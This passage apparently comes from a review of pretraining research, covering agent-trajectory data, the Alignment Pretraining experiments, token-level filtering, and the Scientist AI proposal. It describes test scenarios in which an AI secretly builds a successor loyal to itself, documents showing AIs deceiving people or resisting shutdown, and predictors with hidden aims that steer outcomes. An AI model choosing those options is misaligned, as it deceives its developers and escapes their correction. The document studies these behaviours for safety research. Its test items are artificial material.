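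ROME was trained on more than a million trajectories and scored 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but that score reflects continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, so it can't show what changes when the pretraining data include records of agents at work.

### Why reasoning data was not enough

AliceAI's last stage mixed reasoning problems with agent trajectories, and the reasoning problems had a very large effect, either alone or in combination with the trajectories. The base model solved 33.3% of the problems in the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, before the stage and 96.7% after it, with 32 attempts at each problem. A model that reasons this much better might also be a better agent, whether or not it was trained on trajectories.

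Early experiments by Yandex's Alice team suggest that a reasoning stage without tool-use data doesn't prepare a model well enough for agent training. The team trained a model this way, then gave it and a Qwen base model the same agent training. The Yandex model did much worse than Qwen on most agent tests. When the team added trajectories from synthetic environments and converted text to the reasoning stage, most of the gap closed, and the model matched or beat Qwen on some tasks. It also trained more stably under reinforcement learning and reached a higher level of performance. The team gives no figures for these comparisons.

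One explanation is that a mathematics problem contains everything the solver needs, while an agent has to find out what it doesn't know. In the keys example, the agent can't work out by reasoning alone that the program stores "Tom's phone" with a capital letter. It has to look, or make an edit and see what breaks. A model trained on text that shows backtracking and subgoals learns to revise its own reasoning, but not in response to what the environment returns. Even within mathematics, the Alice team found that selecting solutions for backtracking added little once they had selected for length.

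The trajectories may still have contributed only part of the gain on SWE-bench Verified. In separate experiments, adding programming trajectories and related examples raised results on the team's software engineering evaluation by 3 points, compared with 23.2 points for the whole stage. The two experiments may have started from models of different quality, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that trajectories help most when the model can also reason well.

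Records don't have to be complete either. Su and colleagues compared 50 billion tokens of their converted web text with 50 billion tokens that also included old trajectories rewritten as choices. The converted text alone raised English BrowseComp from 26.9% to 31.4%, and the mixture scored the same. The mixture was 3.1 points better on the Chinese version and 2.9 points worse on GAIA, a difference of three questions out of 103. The converted text contains analyses, first actions and reasoned answers, but no results from an environment. So at least for web search, much of the benefit seems to come from practice at breaking down a question and deciding where to look.

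### Format, routine or planning

Training on records of agents at work could improve a model in several ways without giving it any new ability to plan. At its simplest, the model may just get used to the format.

The format of the agent's record affects how many problems a model solves. When Qin and colleagues wrote the record entirely in JSON, a strict notation for structured data, Qwen3.5-35B solved 4.3% of a sample of 100 problems. It solved 33.0% when the record used free text for thoughts and labelled tags for commands and results. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so its knowledge of planning was too. Showing it three steps of another model's work also helped, as it solved only 24.0% without them.

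A small amount of fine-tuning can make up for some differences between base models. After training on the same 70,000 examples, Qwen3-30B rose from 7.4% to 19.6% on SWE-bench Verified, while the stronger Qwen3.5-35B rose only from 34.2% to 37.5%. The gap shrank from 27 points to 18. The weaker model's low initial score was probably due in part to unfamiliarity with what the test required.

But learning the format can't explain most of the results above. In the ASAP study, the model's commands were almost always valid before it trained on the trajectories. In the comparisons after identical training, both versions had learned the format. Their function-calling scores hardly differed, but scores on long programming tasks improved by 5 points for Youtu-LLM and 23 for AliceAI.

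Another possibility is that the model learns a routine. Good programming agents tend to read the relevant files, reproduce the problem, edit, test and submit, in that order. A model could learn this sequence as it learns the parts of a formal letter, without choosing any step for its consequences. A better routine would produce more edits, more tests and fewer loops. The speed of learning also fits this explanation. In AgentFounder, the average score on several benchmarks rose by 8.0 points over 315 billion tokens, and 3.8 of those points came in the first 15 billion.

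A routine alone less easily explains why the patches got better, or Youtu-LLM's results over repeated attempts. With eight attempts per problem, the share of SWE-bench problems that the model solved at least once rose by 7.2 points, from 26.2% to 33.4%, compared with 5.3 points for a single attempt. If the model had only become more reliable, the gain would have been larger for a single attempt. The model was solving problems that the other version rarely or never solved, perhaps because it planned better, knew more about code or could make use of longer records.

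An agent could also plan better without more latent planning. Trajectories usually contain written thoughts, and Youtu-LLM's rewritten reasoning has a labelled section for the plan. Once a model has written "store every name in lower case too", it can read that plan at every later step. It needs latent planning only for what it hasn't written down, including the choice of that sentence. Trajectory data might therefore teach a model to write out its plans without changing its internal planning much.

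### Comparing the insides of the models

Most of this evidence is about behaviour. Su and colleagues made one internal comparison, of how AgentFounder and the original Qwen model route tokens. Each layer in models of this type has many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. On questions from the Chinese BrowseComp test, AgentFounder's last layers spread tokens more evenly across experts than Qwen's did. This shows that the training changed the model's internal computation, but more even routing could accompany almost any change in ability, and it doesn't indicate whether the model represents a goal or a later step.

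Neither Arghal and colleagues nor Hanna and Ameisen compared a model before and after a stage of training on agent trajectories, so their studies of planning don't show what that training changes.

Such a comparison would start with two versions of one model, such as the ASAP model at the end of its second and third stages, plus a control trained on equally long ordinary documents. Researchers would give all three the same unfinished record, stopping just before the next thought. A probe could test whether a model's activations at that point predict which file it will edit several steps later. To check for latent planning, the researchers would then replace those activations with ones from a run that led to a different file, and see whether the model also reads different files before it makes the edit.

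The main obstacle is access to the models. Qin and colleagues used an internal model, and Yandex has released only the version of AliceAI from after the stage that added the agent data.

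## Does filtering, adding or rewriting text change how a model behaves as an agent?

Training on records of agents at work mostly makes a model better at reaching goals that a user sets. Whether the model tends to lie, gain power or avoid being switched off when it has the chance is a separate question. Developers can try to influence that tendency by removing, adding or rewriting pretraining text. Researchers have tested removal and addition by training models from scratch, but the most ambitious plan for rewriting is still mainly theoretical.

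### Models that differ in what they read about AI

Many novels, films and research papers describe AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. If a model learns from this text and a user then tells it that it is an AI, it may predict that it will act the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* is a test of this idea. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The four main versions differ only in their text about AI:

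- One learned from ordinary web text.
- One learned from the same text with most mentions of AI filtered out.
- One learned from ordinary text plus documents in which AI systems misbehave.
- One learned from ordinary text plus documents in which AI systems behave well.

In the last two versions, the added documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

The blocklist filter removed any document with a term such as "OpenAI", "large language models" or "HAL 9000", the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also removed documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a negative word, such as "kills". The two rules removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents, many of which were neutral. The researchers replaced the removed text by repeating some of what remained.

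Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions to test the models, based on writing about AI safety. In one, the model being tested has to design its own successor, and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The misaligned option, the one that goes against the developers' intentions, usually offers something useful for almost any goal, such as resources or survival.

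Other language models then wrote nearly 15 million documents to match 2,671 of these questions. For each question, about 2,800 documents show an AI in a similar situation choosing the aligned action, and about as many show it choosing the misaligned one. The documents are news articles, lectures, research papers and science fiction. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

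The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

| Text about AI | Matched questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. Adding misaligned examples affected only the matched questions. Filtering contributed little once aligned examples were present, since doing both gave 4% on each set. Aligned examples may have had a larger effect than filtering because they often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, while filtered text rarely shows an AI in such a situation.

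The model trained on ordinary text scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so it had only a slight preference. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because the researchers presented the options in both orders. The filtered model's 31% is better evidence that text about AI matters, since ignorance alone should move a score toward 50%. But the ordinary model had the strongest bias toward options in one position, which may account for part of the gap between the two models.

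Stories about kind AIs worked much less well than the synthetic documents. The researchers rewrote public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the characters a loyal AI companion, and added the rewritten novels during midtraining. Most of the text in a novel isn't about the AI companion, and the plots have little in common with a task like designing a successor. The synthetic documents were short, dense and close to the test questions, so it's hard to say whether they worked better because of their format or because they resembled the test.

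### A reversal after post-training

All versions then received the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers also trained versions in which they added the synthetic documents only late, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens at the end. The table gives results on the matched questions. After post-training, the researchers included a statement in the prompt that the model was an AI assistant.

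| Text about AI | Misaligned choices before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 31% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Aligned examples in midtraining only | 6% | 20% |
| Aligned examples at the very end | 1% | 14% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned examples in midtraining only | 67% | 47% |
| Misaligned examples at the very end | 74% | 48% |

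The effect of the aligned examples persisted after post-training. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training selects among characters that a model has already learned. The slight rise from 9% to 12% may be due to the safety examples in post-training, which dealt mainly with misuse by people rather than deception or power-seeking by an AI.

The model trained on misaligned examples throughout pretraining was the worst of the four main versions before post-training, but afterwards it surprisingly did better than both the ordinary and the filtered models. The same happened on the held-out questions, where it chose the misaligned option 19% of the time, compared with 39% for the ordinary model.

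One explanation is that a model trained on a lot of bad behaviour early learns to represent it as something distinct, which post-training can then suppress. However, this model's rate had already dropped sharply near the start of midtraining, when its training data still contained the same proportion of misaligned documents. The researchers have no explanation for that drop. They also trained each version only once, so the reversal might not replicate. It doesn't make misaligned text harmless, because the models first trained on it late were still worse than the ordinary model after post-training.

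Aligned examples also work when added late. Half a billion tokens of them at the end of training achieved nearly as much as five billion spread throughout, so developers could treat an existing base model without retraining it from scratch. The results are therefore not specific to early pretraining. A base model's answers depend heavily on the text about AI it was trained on most recently, and in most cases post-training reduces that dependence without removing it.

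### What two-option questions can measure

A model answers each of these questions with just a letter. The question describes the situation and both actions, so the model doesn't have to think of the misaligned plan, work out its steps or carry it out. The scores therefore measure the model's inclination to choose the misaligned action rather than its ability to plan.

To check their questions, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to answer as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and it chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time. When they asked it to answer as a misaligned AI would, it chose that option 99% of the time. The instructions changed which character the model answered as, while its abilities stayed the same.

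Better general ability doesn't explain the effect of the aligned examples either. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout averaged 45% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. Its scores on everyday physical reasoning and easy science questions fell by 11 points each. None of these tests measures planning, so the study doesn't show whether the added text affected it.

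Two-option questions are good for comparing models, because every model chooses between the same actions and researchers can vary the wording and order. They are a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in use. A 9% score doesn't mean that an agent would deceive its developers in 9% of tasks, since real tasks seldom offer deception as an explicit choice. The score may also miss misbehavior that develops over a long task, or include choices the model might never make unprompted.

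Even the held-out questions are fairly close to the training documents. The same model wrote both sets of questions from texts on AI safety, and the aligned option often involves telling the developers something or accepting a restriction, so a model could learn to recognise that kind of answer. The versions of the model hardly differed on a questionnaire about general personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, which suggests the change was fairly narrow.

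The rates stayed about the same when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary programming and multiple-choice data. But fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips made all four main versions broadly misaligned, including the one trained on millions of documents about well-behaved AI.

### Removing medicine one token at a time

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a subject more precisely than a blocklist that discards whole documents can. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve everything else, including biology.

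Filtering by token can keep most of a useful page. An article about growing vegetables without soil, for instance, might mention in passing that the method prevents food poisoning. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can take out the few medical words. Rathi and Radford did this in three steps:

1. They labelled tokens in a sample of documents as medical or not, using features that a sparse autoencoder had found in an existing model.
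2. They trained a small classifier on these labels, so that it could label the whole corpus cheaply.
3. They trained new models on the corpus without letting them learn to predict the medical tokens. In one variant the models could still read those tokens as context, and in another a blank marker replaced them.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. An ordinary model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation to match the largest model trained with blank markers, and about one thirtieth to match the one trained with document filtering. Both filters became more effective as the models grew, because ordinary models improved faster at medicine than filtered ones did.

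The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology but no worse at other subjects. To restore the missing ability by fine-tuning, an attacker would need about 13 times as much medical text as for a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

The filter depends on accurate labels. In tests with deliberately added errors, even a small increase in mislabelled tokens made it much less effective. Removing more text can compensate, but makes the model worse at everything else. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

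### Could a filter remove the pursuit of goals?

Medical text is relatively easy to filter out because medicine has its own vocabulary and most text is about something else. Goal pursuit is harder to filter out because it has no vocabulary of its own and appears in most text. For example, in the sentence "Maya wanted her keys, so she hurried to the kitchen and felt in her coat", a filter could delete "wanted her keys", but her movements would still reveal what she was after, and deleting those too would leave almost nothing of the sentence.

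Models can also learn to head for a destination or play to win from bare lists of moves, as they did with the taxi routes and chess games. A filter that looks for words about goals would miss these lists.

Another problem is how much text a filter would remove. If Andreas is right that people write nearly everything for a reason, a thorough filter would leave little beyond instrument readings and automatic logs. Rathi and Radford tried removing up to half of all tokens, and general performance suffered as they removed more. There would also be no clean boundary between the text to remove and the text to keep, as there is between medicine and biology. A model that had never read about anyone wanting anything would be bad at understanding requests, and probably at noticing when someone was trying to deceive it.

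Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, and those with blank markers refused about twice as often as an ordinary model after the same training. But refusing a whole subject only requires a model to notice that the text is unfamiliar. The filtered models were worse than ordinary ones at telling neurology from infectious disease, which requires knowing something about both. Telling an honest plan from a deceptive one is more like distinguishing those two fields than refusing a whole subject.

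Neither study tried to remove goal pursuit in general. The blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* removed text about machines with goals but kept text about people with goals, and the resulting model still chose the misaligned option in almost a third of the matched questions. Rathi and Radford suspect that token filtering would also work on stories about misaligned AI or on information about how developers monitor their models. They didn't test this, though it seems plausible for the monitoring information, which has a fairly distinctive vocabulary. Both targets are much narrower than goals in general.

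### One sentence as a fact and as a claim

Another option is to keep the text and change what a model learns from it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea as part of a design called Scientist AI. The core of the design is a Predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, whereas an ordinary language model estimates how likely the words are to appear. LawZero, where Bengio works, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. Given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, the Predictor might answer 0.05.

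Epistemic contextualization would rewrite the corpus before training so that every record is either a fact or something that somebody said. For example, the sentence "The keys are in the drawer" would become one or the other.

| Form | Record | What the Predictor learns directly |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The keys are in the drawer. | The keys are there. |
| Communication act | At 8:05, Tom told Maya that the keys are in the drawer. | Tom said so. |

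The first form is only for direct measurements, the results of running code, and proven statements. Nearly everything else on the web would take the second form. Whether Tom's claim is true then becomes a hidden variable that the Predictor has to estimate, because it helps explain why Tom made the claim.

Suppose the keys had a 30% chance of being in the drawer before Tom spoke. If they are there, he says so with probability 0.9, and if they aren't, he says so with probability 0.2. After hearing him, the probability that they are in the drawer is

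(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66

If an equally reliable person independently says the same thing, the probability rises to 0.90. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to do this on a huge scale by approximating the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a broad set of initial assumptions and all the recorded evidence.

The same rewriting applies to expressions of goals. The line "I must stop them from switching me off" would become a record that a robot in a certain story says these words. An ordinary language model learns to produce the line wherever it fits, whereas the Predictor would learn that a writer gave the line to a robot and would search for an explanation, such as the writer's wish to frighten readers.

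### Training with no stake in the outcome

Relabelling doesn't address every way a predictor could acquire goals. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and wants to forecast the result of a match correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. A system rewarded for correct forecasts could similarly learn to influence events so that its forecasts come true.

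The proposed solution is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing may reward or select a Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Developers fix the dataset in advance and score the Predictor only against that dataset. They may not adjust the Predictor based on whether users liked its answers, or choose between saved versions based on what happened after release.

Bengio and colleagues express this as a symmetry. Let σ be any way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged. Let σQ be the Predictor Q with its answers swapped to match. The training objective J is consequence-invariant if

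J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every such σ. For example, if a future coin toss is equally likely to give heads or tails, swapping the two must not change a Predictor's score. An objective that rewarded the Predictor for making heads come up would fail this test.

Even a Predictor that satisfies the symmetry perfectly could still do some steering. Bengio and colleagues describe a point that moves left or right along a line, partly in response to the Predictor's forecasts. An invariant Predictor can't push the point toward +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour would push it toward −5. But it could push the point toward zero, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry's protection therefore depends on how many swaps like this exchange of left and right exist.

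These two parts lead to the claim that a predictor can understand goals without adopting them. The Predictor has to represent Maya's goal to forecast where she will look, but its training score doesn't improve if she finds her keys. The same was true of the predictor in the seekers and wanderers example.

Ordinary pretraining already seems to meet the informal version of this requirement, because it also uses a fixed corpus and the loss on a document doesn't depend on the effects of the model's output. The main differences are that Scientist AI would apply the rule to all later training as well, and would use contextualized data so that the Predictor doesn't learn to speak as the people in its training data.

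The results on AI text give some reason to doubt that labels alone would be enough. The synthetic documents described AI systems from the outside, in news reports, lectures and stories, yet models acted on those descriptions when the prompt told them that they were AIs. Scientist AI has a further safeguard, because people would ask the Predictor only whether a statement is true, not what it chooses to do. Researchers could measure how much the labels add by training two models on the same misaligned documents, with every claim attributed to a source in one model's copy, and asking both models the same questions.

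### The safety argument and its assumptions

The Predictor wouldn't release its answers directly. Surrounding code would first ask it how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is otherwise. The difference is

logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld)

where logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If it reaches a set threshold, the system gives no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance of harm from answering at 30%. If the chance were 1% without an answer, the difference would be about 3.75.

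This guardrail depends on the Predictor being honest about harm, so Bengio and colleagues try to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous one. They call a Predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, releasing its answers raises the risk of the specified harm by more than an agreed amount. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss.
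2. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts.
3. Assume that training multiplies the share in any band by at most C.
4. Then the share in every band is at most C × R, and so is the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

If one Predictor in a million were dangerous and training could raise that share at most a hundredfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in 10,000. The argument therefore depends on whether R and C are small.

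Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them, always in the same direction. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal toward dangerous Predictors.

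The whole argument also needs several things to be true about the data and the target:

- The rewriting process sorts facts from claims reliably enough, and nobody has selected the data to steer the result.
- The truth of claims explains what people write better than other hidden variables do, and the Predictor gives statements their intended meaning.
- With enough computation, training approaches the Bayesian posterior.
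- The posterior recognises the relevant dangers, and many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk.
- Designers can describe the harm they want to avoid.

Even then, the result covers only misalignment that arises inside the Predictor, not honest mistakes, misuse, or agents built around it.

Little of this has experimental support so far. The paper, from July 2026, sets out requirements for contextualization but no finished method, and leaves the empirical tests to future work. R and C are also hard to measure. Randomly initialised networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't estimate what share of good Predictors would be dangerous by sampling such networks. They could search for dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but this might only prove that R is too large, not that it is small enough.

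### Objections and replies

Most web text would become records of what people said, so the Predictor would have few plain facts to learn from outside science and mathematics. It might then treat a question about what is true as a question about what people usually say. Bengio and colleagues would require it to estimate the truth of every recorded claim during training, so that it practises on all subjects. They expect it to learn to estimate truth rather than what people usually say, because one fact can explain many people's statements at once. That seems right for a claim about where some keys are, but it is less obvious when a shared mistake or a common interest explains the statements just as well. They accept that this needs testing.

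A more serious worry is that a capable Predictor could contain a hidden optimiser, a part of the network that pursues its own aim. The illustration of 10,000 independent errors doesn't address this worry, because one hidden aim could produce all the errors together. The reply is that networks with such an aim are still rare among those with similar loss, and that training doesn't favour them. But networks that predict people well, which training does favour, need machinery for modelling goals and plans. C is supposed to capture whether that machinery makes a hidden aim more likely, and nobody knows its value.

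The design offers a partial check. A second component, the Explainer, would have to state the reasons behind a prediction in ordinary language, and the Predictor would assign a probability to each reason. A hidden aim might then appear in the reasons or make them inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in the stated reasons.

Predictions can also change what they predict, as when a forecast of a bank's collapse causes a run on it. Several different forecasts might each come true if released, so accuracy isn't enough to choose between them. In the proposed design, the surrounding code would choose by published rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. People could then inspect how the choice is made, though someone would still have to write good rules.

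Finally, a system that can forecast the results of actions needs little added to become an agent. A short program could list possible actions, use the Predictor to find which is most likely to achieve some goal, and carry that one out. The combined system would have a goal even though the Predictor had none. Bengio and colleagues don't deny this. They want any agency to be in the surrounding code, where people can read the goal and a guardrail can block harmful steps, and they leave the safety of such agents to later work.
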